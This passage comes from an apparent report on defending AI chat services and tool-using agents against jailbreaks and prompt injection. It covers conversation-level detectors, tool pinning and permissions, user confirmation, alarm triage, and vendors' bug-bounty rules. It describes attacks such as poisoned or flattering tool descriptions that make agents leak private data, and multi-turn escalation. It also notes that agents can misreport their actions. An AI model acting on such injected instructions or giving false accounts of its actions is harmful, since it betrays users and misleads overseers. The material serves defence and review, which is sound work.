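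Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses everything else in the conversation. This rule helps against persistent attackers, since removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. But it also means that one mistaken refusal blocks the rest of a harmless conversation. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, THRD raised refusals by 2.8 percentage points on both models. If each such message carries an independent 2.8% risk of triggering the rule, a user who sends five of them has a 13% chance of being blocked. XSTest doesn't measure this effect because it uses single messages.

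Mishra and colleagues recommend a gentler sequence in which the system asks the user to clarify, then adds confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the conversation only if the risk persists. This seems better suited to a detector that is often wrong, although a determined attacker can lie when asked to clarify.

A detector has to drop part of a long conversation. The hierarchical model keeps only the last 24 messages and up to 256 tokens of each, so it can lose both the start of a slow escalation and the end of a long reply. Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping only the riskiest entities in their record of disclosures, but they note that a short memory could miss someone who appears early and again much later. The drawback of keeping everything is that the record would become a profile of the people discussed.

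An attacker can also open a new chat and, if the attack has a short effective horizon, may need to send only the last few messages there. All five systems judge one conversation at a time, so evidence from the first chat doesn't count in the second. Account records would help a service willing to store more about its users, but the attacker can then open another account.

False alarms also accumulate in account records. At a false positive rate of 2.8%, a person with 50 harmless conversations has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. An account-level rule would therefore have to require several alarms before acting. Even then, people who regularly discuss sensitive subjects would reach the limit sooner than others.

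### Controlling which tools an agent sees

None of these detectors reads tool documents. A defence against tool-selection injections has to work even if nobody notices anything wrong with a tool's description.

The simplest measure is for a company to limit its agent to tools from publishers it has checked, which keeps strangers' documents out of the library. This stops ToolHijacker if the attacker can't get approval, and it stops ToolFlood from filling the shortlist with tools from unknown accounts. But a real provider that exaggerates the quality of its weather service could still pass the check. Approval is also of limited use if it covers everything on a server at once, as it does in most MCP clients.

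A publisher might also pass the check and then change the tool. Pinning keeps such a change from going unnoticed. The client stores a fingerprint of the approved tool document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Each time the server presents the tool, the client compares its current fingerprint with the stored one and withholds a changed document from the agent until someone has reviewed it. For example, a weather tool might ask only for a city when the company approves it and later add a field for the user's phone number. The fingerprints would no longer match, so the agent wouldn't read the new version before the review.

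The fingerprint has to cover the tool's parameters as well as its description, because a new parameter can request private data and even renaming one can affect which tool the agent chooses. Legitimate updates will also trigger reviews, and delaying those updates may leave the agent with outdated instructions.

Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was persuasive from the start. It also can't detect a change in the code on the publisher's server, which might start storing every location it receives while the description stays the same. And if a new tool with a more attractive description joins the library, the agent may switch to it even though every older document is unchanged.

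Tool poisoning needs a different defence, because a poisoned description can influence how the agent uses other tools. An operator can keep servers' descriptions apart by giving each server its own model session. The session that handles the user's mailbox then never reads the weather tool's description, so it doesn't receive any command hidden there to forward messages.

Some part of the system still has to choose which server handles a request. If it chooses by reading the publishers' descriptions, a tool-selection injection can still work there. The sessions must also exchange results, and free text from the weather session could carry a command into the mailbox session. The operator can reduce that risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as a temperature and a chance of rain. This works poorly for tasks such as summarising a document, where the useful result is free text.

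### Limiting what a chosen tool can do

An operator can also limit the harm a tool can do, on the assumption that the agent will sometimes choose the wrong one. For example, ordinary code outside the model can let a weather tool receive only a city. In the Attractive Metadata Attack, a malicious tool asks for personal details. With this restriction, the tool would receive an empty field even if the model tried to fill it in.

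Permissions also need to account for how tools combine. Data theft requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, so removing any one of them prevents it. The last is hard to remove because every call to an outside tool sends its arguments to the tool's publisher. If email is blocked but search requests allow free text, data can still leave through a search.

Strict limits also make tools somewhat less useful, because a delivery tool needs an address and a travel tool may need a passport number. Permissions should therefore depend on the task as well as the tool, which takes more work to set up than a list of allowed tools.

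Permissions do little about ToolTweak's milder goal. A captured weather service that works and receives only a city name stays within its limits and still takes business from its rivals. Permissions also can't stop an action the user is generally allowed to take, such as the manager's message to her team about the absence record.

Fixed rules about actions can help even when the agent has been persuaded, although the benefit in TACT-Bench's simulated shop was modest.

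Mishra and colleagues propose extending their running score to agents by treating each tool call as part of the conversation. The system would track how many data sources an agent has accessed, how sensitive those sources are and whether the agent's privileges are growing. It might detect someone copying a customer database through hundreds of small queries, each of which is allowed. They present this as a design that still needs testing.

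### Asking before the agent acts

A confirmation request lets the user stop a tool call before it runs. It works best if it shows the details that matter, such as the recipient and full text of a message. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs. A user who sees that a weather tool is about to receive their phone number can refuse.

The same user may be unable to tell whether the agent picked the right weather tool. A request to call an unfamiliar service with the word "Leeds" looks harmless and usually is. User confirmation therefore prevents harmful actions better than it corrects a tool choice manipulated by an injection.

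Confirmation also depends on asking the right person. The victim of a prompt injection has a reason to object, but a user attempting a jailbreak will approve the action. The customer trying to redirect a gift card shouldn't be the one to confirm the new address, so the shop needs a rule or an employee to decide.

The request may also need to include some history. "Delete these compressed files?" raises little concern, even if an earlier call deleted the original document and the files contain the only remaining copy. The system has to know about that earlier call to ask "Delete the only remaining copy of this document?" instead.

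If an agent asks for approval of every call, the important requests are mixed in with dozens of trivial ones, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. An operator can instead let the agent read a forecast without asking and require confirmation only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This assumes the operator can tell in advance which calls are consequential, which is difficult when the harm comes from a combination of ordinary calls.

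## How people judge which cases cross a trust boundary

A detector's alarm means only that a conversation resembles an attack. A person still has to determine whether it was one, whether it worked and whom it affected. When attacks are rare, most of that effort goes into reviewing harmless conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

Corll's formula caught 90.8% of the attacks in its test and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Suppose a service runs a detector with those rates on a million conversations, 1,000 of which are attacks. The detector would flag 908 attacks and 11,988 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so only about 7% of the 12,896 flagged conversations would be attacks.

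In Corll's own test, 81.5% of the alarms were for real attacks. The error rates are the same, but attacks made up about 5.5% of the test conversations, probably a far higher share than on an ordinary service.

| Attacks per million conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 11,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 908 | 11,988 | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43.3% |
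| About 55,200, as in Corll's test | About 50,100 | About 11,400 | 81.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every case. A quick way to get the same result is to multiply the odds of an attack by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (0.908 / 0.012) ≈ odds before × 76

If one in 1,000 conversations is an attack, an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to about 1:13. The alarm is strong evidence, but the flagged conversation is still probably harmless.

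At three minutes per alarm, one person would need about 16 working weeks to review the queue and would learn nothing about the 92 attacks the detector missed. Someone reading unflagged conversations at random would find one missed attack in roughly every 10,700 conversations.

Even the labels in such a test depend on judgement. Corll included 60 conversations in which one turn came from a jailbreak prompt and the rest were innocent, and counted all 60 as harmless. This makes sense for a detector meant to find persistence, but another reviewer could reasonably call them failed attacks, which would slightly change what the false positive rate measures.

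### What a reviewer needs to find out

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify. Five questions resolve many difficult cases: who wrote the text, whose authority the action used, what changed outside the writer's own session, whether the user agreed, and whether anyone can reproduce the result.

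Suppose an agent sends a user's phone number to a weather service. If the user asked it to, there is nothing to investigate. If the request came from the tool's description, the tool's publisher wrote it, and the agent used the user's authority to carry it out. The tool call could be identical in both cases, so the system's logs have to record where each piece of text came from.

The reviewer also has to check what happened, because a model's account of its actions can be false. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in the company's assistant, excludes cases where the model only simulates running code. If an agent replies that it has deleted a database, the database's own records are much better evidence of the deletion than the reply, which is weak evidence.

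Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges without any interaction from the victim. It rates the same injection one level lower, as Important, if the victim has to click something. The click lowers the severity rating but doesn't excuse the attack. That seems right, because the victim may have clicked without knowing what would follow, which makes it hard to treat the click as consent.

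Some users approve an agent's edits in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that accepts all edits to files in its working directory, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic treats this as the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. But that user probably approved the edits with their own task in mind, and may never have considered an edit prompted by a stranger's text. A reviewer should find out what the user saw and what they could reasonably have expected.

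Reproducing an attack is difficult because a model may respond differently each time. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party injections in its public safety programme only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time. Ten replays can't reliably show whether an attack meets this threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of such tests, while one with a true rate of 30% would succeed at least five times in 15% of them.

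A reproducibility threshold helps reviewers discard flukes, but it measures danger poorly. An injection that works 30% of the time would hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read it. If an agent has already sent out someone's data, that is a breach even if nobody can reproduce it.

### Harm and authority are separate scales

Reviewers can easily confuse how much harm the content or action could cause with whether a party with less authority used a component's greater authority for its own purposes. A case can rank high on either and low on the other.

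| Case | Harm | Use of another party's authority |
|---|---|---|
| A user coaxes out profanity | Slight | None |
| A user extracts dangerous instructions | Grave | None |
| A flattering tool description wins a job that the tool does honestly | Slight, mostly to rival publishers | Disputed, because the publisher influenced the choice but the agent did what the user wanted |
| A tool description makes an agent send private data elsewhere | Grave | Clear |
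| A researcher asks alarming but legitimate questions | Slight if the questions are what they seem | None |

The profanity case is a successful jailbreak if the service forbids swearing, and hardly matters otherwise. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak that its public programme won't reward.

The second case shows why a single scale doesn't work. The user broke the operator's rules, but used only their existing access to the model and took nothing from anyone else's account. A security team that looked only for stolen authority would close the case, but the misuse team should treat it as urgent, because the instructions could hurt people who have never used the service.

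In the third case, the publisher's text crossed a trust boundary, but so does every tool document an agent reads, so the crossing alone can't be the offence. The reviewer has to decide whether the description was accurate and whether the user got what they asked for. This looks like marketing if the service works as described, but it is closer to fraud if the description claims accuracy the service doesn't have, even though no private data moved.

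The fourth case ranks high on both scales and is the easiest to classify once someone has traced the data. The fifth is hard to classify because the evidence is often outside the conversation. A penetration tester hired by a company to attack its own systems may send a model the same questions as a criminal would. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

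Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing is in the high-risk group, which the company expects to block until it can better limit access to known good actors. It also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin". Some of the researcher's blocked questions would therefore be false positives that Anthropic has chosen to accept.

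### Grading the harm of a jailbreak

Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4, on which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score combines four factors:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
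- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For instance, they might raise it if the technique has produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

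The capability gain depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic imagines a model that an attacker has jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores 0. A reviewer can't rate such a case from the transcript alone, because the rating also depends on what attackers could do without the model.

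This scale measures only harm. None of its four factors concerns whose authority the attacker used, so the scale can rank the second of the five cases but would help little with the third or fourth. Microsoft's classification has nearly the opposite emphasis. It grades prompt injections by what they do to another user and assesses manipulated output separately, as content.

### Which reports the companies accept

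Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all invite outsiders to report flaws. Their rules for these reports show how each company distinguishes a security vulnerability from a problem with what the model wrote.

| Company | A user jailbreaks their own session | A third party's text manipulates someone else's session | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Normally earns no bounty; researchers can report it as "AI derived harm" | Counts if it takes another user's data or acts with their privileges | Must work on the latest version |
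| Google | Excluded; goes to in-product feedback | Counts if it has a listed result, such as changing the victim's account or leaking data | The 2025 rules linked rewards to probability and impact |
| OpenAI | Excluded from the public safety programme; some private campaigns accept it | Counts if it makes an agent act harmfully or leak sensitive data | At least 50% of the time |
| Anthropic | Excluded from the main security bounty; separate channels accept some kinds | The main policy doesn't name prompt injection | Reports need detailed, reproducible steps |

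A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explicitly accepted two kinds of prompt injection, those that changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it and those that entered a tool whose response was used for decisions directly affecting victims. In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a new programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections and jailbreaks are outside its scope, but attacks that alter a victim's data or leak sensitive information without approval are inside it. This most likely means that an injection earns a reward only if it produces one of those results.

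Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty. They typically affect only the user's own session, they are hard to check for duplicates, and there may be infinitely many of them. Only the first is about the effect on other people. The other two explain why jailbreaks are a poor fit for a scheme that pays the first person to report each flaw, but they don't make a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions less serious.

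Google still wants to hear about such cases. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct people to the feedback button inside each product because it records the context and model version that Google's safety staff need. So an "out of scope" verdict sometimes means another team should handle the report.

Anthropic has the most reporting channels. Its main bounty covers infrastructure and code, and the policy gives an email address for jailbreaks. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on any forbidden question. *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and the company has opened another programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. OpenAI runs private campaigns on biological risks. Both companies prioritise jailbreaks by the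 harm they could do.

Three of the companies discount harmful information that was already available. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could find with a search engine. Google's 2025 rules excluded harmful answers already available online, and Anthropic's capability-gain factor has the same effect. This is sensible for awarding prizes, but reviewers may disagree about whether facts scattered across the internet are equivalent to a model's organised answer.

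The disagreements are clearer in the fourth of the five cases, where a tool description makes an agent send private data elsewhere. If this attack works 30% of the time without the user clicking anything, it is Critical under Microsoft's severity table, although Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out. OpenAI's rule on third-party injections would exclude it. Google would probably accept it because of the leaked data. Anthropic's main policy is unclear here because it covers flaws in code but excludes issues with a model's responses, and this attack involves both.

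The companies also differ in how they treat a model's hidden instructions. Microsoft doesn't count extracting them as a vulnerability, Google's 2025 rules counted it only if the instructions contained sensitive information, and Anthropic publishes its own.

### Tools that a user chose to install

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients shouldn't believe a server's claims about its tools unless they trust the server, but this rule doesn't settle when to trust one. An agent still has to use the descriptions to pick a tool, and the rule allows flattering descriptions from a trusted server.

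The rule also leaves responsibility open to dispute. Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities that depend on a user's configuration or on unlikely actions, as well as third-party flaws without a qualifying effect on its own service. Installing a tool is an ordinary thing to do with an agent, and few people read every description first, though someone who installed a malicious tool did make a choice. In early 2026, a temporary bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. The same tool document could therefore count as a vulnerability in one agent and as the owner's mistake in another.

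OpenAI includes risks from MCP in its programme, but its rule on injections requires a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data. A weather tool that gives accurate answers but is selected too often causes neither. Microsoft's table classifies attacks that merely influence a model's output as a content-related issue, and a manipulated tool choice might fall into that category.

A more promising comparison is Google's 2025 abuse rules, under which it accepted reports of techniques for inflating a Google Maps listing's score with many fake reviews, but not reports that one business had fake ratings. By the same reasoning, a method that reliably controls which tool is selected across a whole marketplace would be worth reporting, but a single boastful tool description would not. Google may not have adopted this view for tools, but it is a workable way to separate a flaw in the system from one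 publisher's behaviour.

### Whether the reviewer has to be a person

Many of the attack studies used language models as judges. In MultiBreak and MT-AgentRisk, those judges agreed with people about 93% to 94% of the time, which suggests that models can do much of the routine judging.

Agreement rates can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 7% of alarms are real, a judge that dismisses every alarm will agree with a perfect reviewer 93% of the time while catching nothing. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

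κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge reaches each verdict. For the judge that dismisses everything, both rates are 0.93, so its kappa is 0. An operator choosing a model judge should therefore ask for separate error rates on real and false alarms, measured on alarms from the operator's own detector.

Model judges also disagree. Foot-in-the-Door's high success rate on GPT-5 mostly disappeared when three judges had to agree. One model's verdict may reflect its own standards as much as the attack. Requiring unanimity removes many doubtful successes, but it can also discard real ones, and judges with similar training may still make the same mistake.

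People don't always catch more than language models do. In the tests of manipulated skills, human reviewers almost never blocked the covert version and missed the obvious one about one time in twelve. Language models caught the covert version somewhat more often, but they also did poorly. These results give little support for having a person inspect every skill on the grounds that people notice what models miss.

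Most of these comparisons concern whether content was harmful or an attack succeeded, not how well people or models judge whose authority an action used. Ordinary software can answer part of that question from logs, such as which account sent a message and where the data went. A person is more useful when the answer depends on facts the system doesn't have, such as whether a company hired the researcher who is asking about its network. People also have to decide the policy when the existing rules don't fit, as with the flattering description. This work requires far fewer people than reading every alarm.

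### What happens when the queue is too long

Human review can break down quickly, as it recently has in bug bounty programs. Their reviewers check reports of ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks, but face a similar problem. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Google described the vast majority of the automated submissions as invalid.

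Apple limited the number of open reports in its own scheme in August 2026 for much the same reason. In *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, Ticong (2026) describes concern that the flood would delay credible reports. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already announced the end of their bounty in January.

AI also finds genuine flaws, so rejecting everything it writes would be a bad solution. TechRadar notes that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September, and attributes much of the increase to AI. Anthropic's more practical policy requires a working demonstration and lets the company close theoretical reports from scanners or AI. This shifts some of the verification to the person making the report.

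Attackers could hide one serious attack by flooding the review queue with thousands of conversations that trigger the detector but contain nothing forbidden. Reviewers who worked through the alarms in order might not reach the real one until weeks later. Sorting alarms by what the agent did, instead of when they arrived, would make this harder.

Approval fatigue is a related problem for users who confirm an agent's actions. The bounty cases are only indirect evidence of it, since they involve specialists with a backlog, not users clicking "allow". A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. A better test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and measure how often people approve the harmful ones early and late in a session. Modes that accept actions automatically can hide the problem, because users stop seeing requests and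 may take the low number of prompts to mean there are few risks.

### Letting software decide first

Automated first review makes the queue manageable. Suppose a model judge correctly classifies about 94% of the alarms in the earlier example, with the same error rate on real and false ones. It would pass about 854 of the 908 real alarms and 719 of the 11,988 false ones to a person. The queue would shrink from 12,896 cases to about 1,573, more than half of them real.

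This adds 54 missed attacks to the 92 that the detector missed. The assumption is also generous, because a model judge might flag some of the same role-play and fiction that set off Corll's patterns. To see how often this happens, an operator could have people review a random sample of the alarms that the judge dismissed.

Some decisions have to be made before either reviewer can respond. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, and Google has warned that it may take more than a week to resolve reports of abuse. Those times are reasonable for investigating a flaw, but an agent can delete a file in less than a second, and if the file can't be restored, triage can only establish what the user lost.

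A simple comparison shows when to stop an action on the strength of an alarm alone. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

At p = 7%, blocking is justified only if a missed attack would do more than about 13 times as much harm as a wrong block. Stopping someone's medical records from being sent to a stranger is easily justified if a wrong block only causes an hour's delay. Ending a novelist's conversation because a character sounds threatening probably isn't, even if the alarm is the same.

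Holding an action until someone checks it usually does less harm than refusing it outright. An operator can also make actions reversible, such as by moving files to a recycling bin before deleting them, which lowers L and gives reviewers time to intervene. Neither approach works for dangerous instructions in a chat, because the user can copy the text as soon as it appears. A service has to block those instructions before showing them, and it will sometimes block legitimate researchers too.

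### Reading private conversations

In the example of a million conversations, a team that reads every flagged conversation opens 11,988 harmless ones. Many would contain role-play or fiction, and some would contain things the user has told nobody else. Unlike people who report their own conversations, these users have not chosen to share theirs, and neither have the people they discuss. When people do report a conversation, Microsoft asks researchers for its identifier so that staff can find it, and Google's feedback button sends context along with the report.

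A reviewer who sees only the last message of a Crescendo attack will probably miss the escalation, just as a single-message filter does. Starting with only the flagged message therefore conflicts with the reason for reading whole conversations.

Reviewers can often judge whether an action was authorized with less private text than they need to judge content. To investigate an agent that sent data to an unfamiliar server, a reviewer can start with the tool's name, the recipient, the type of data and the document that prompted the call. The reviewer needs to see the data itself only if those details don't settle the case. For a suspected jailbreak, the reviewer has to read the conversation because the text is the evidence. Automated first review can still reduce how much private text people read, because employees don't have to open a conversation when software correctly dismisses the alarm.

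Reviewers can't resolve some cases without repeating part of the harm. If the manager's message about her employee's illness triggered an alarm, the reviewer might need to read the message to know whether it disclosed anything. One more person would then know about the illness. An operator can limit this by assigning such cases to a small, named group and recording who opens them, but checking still involves some loss of privacy.
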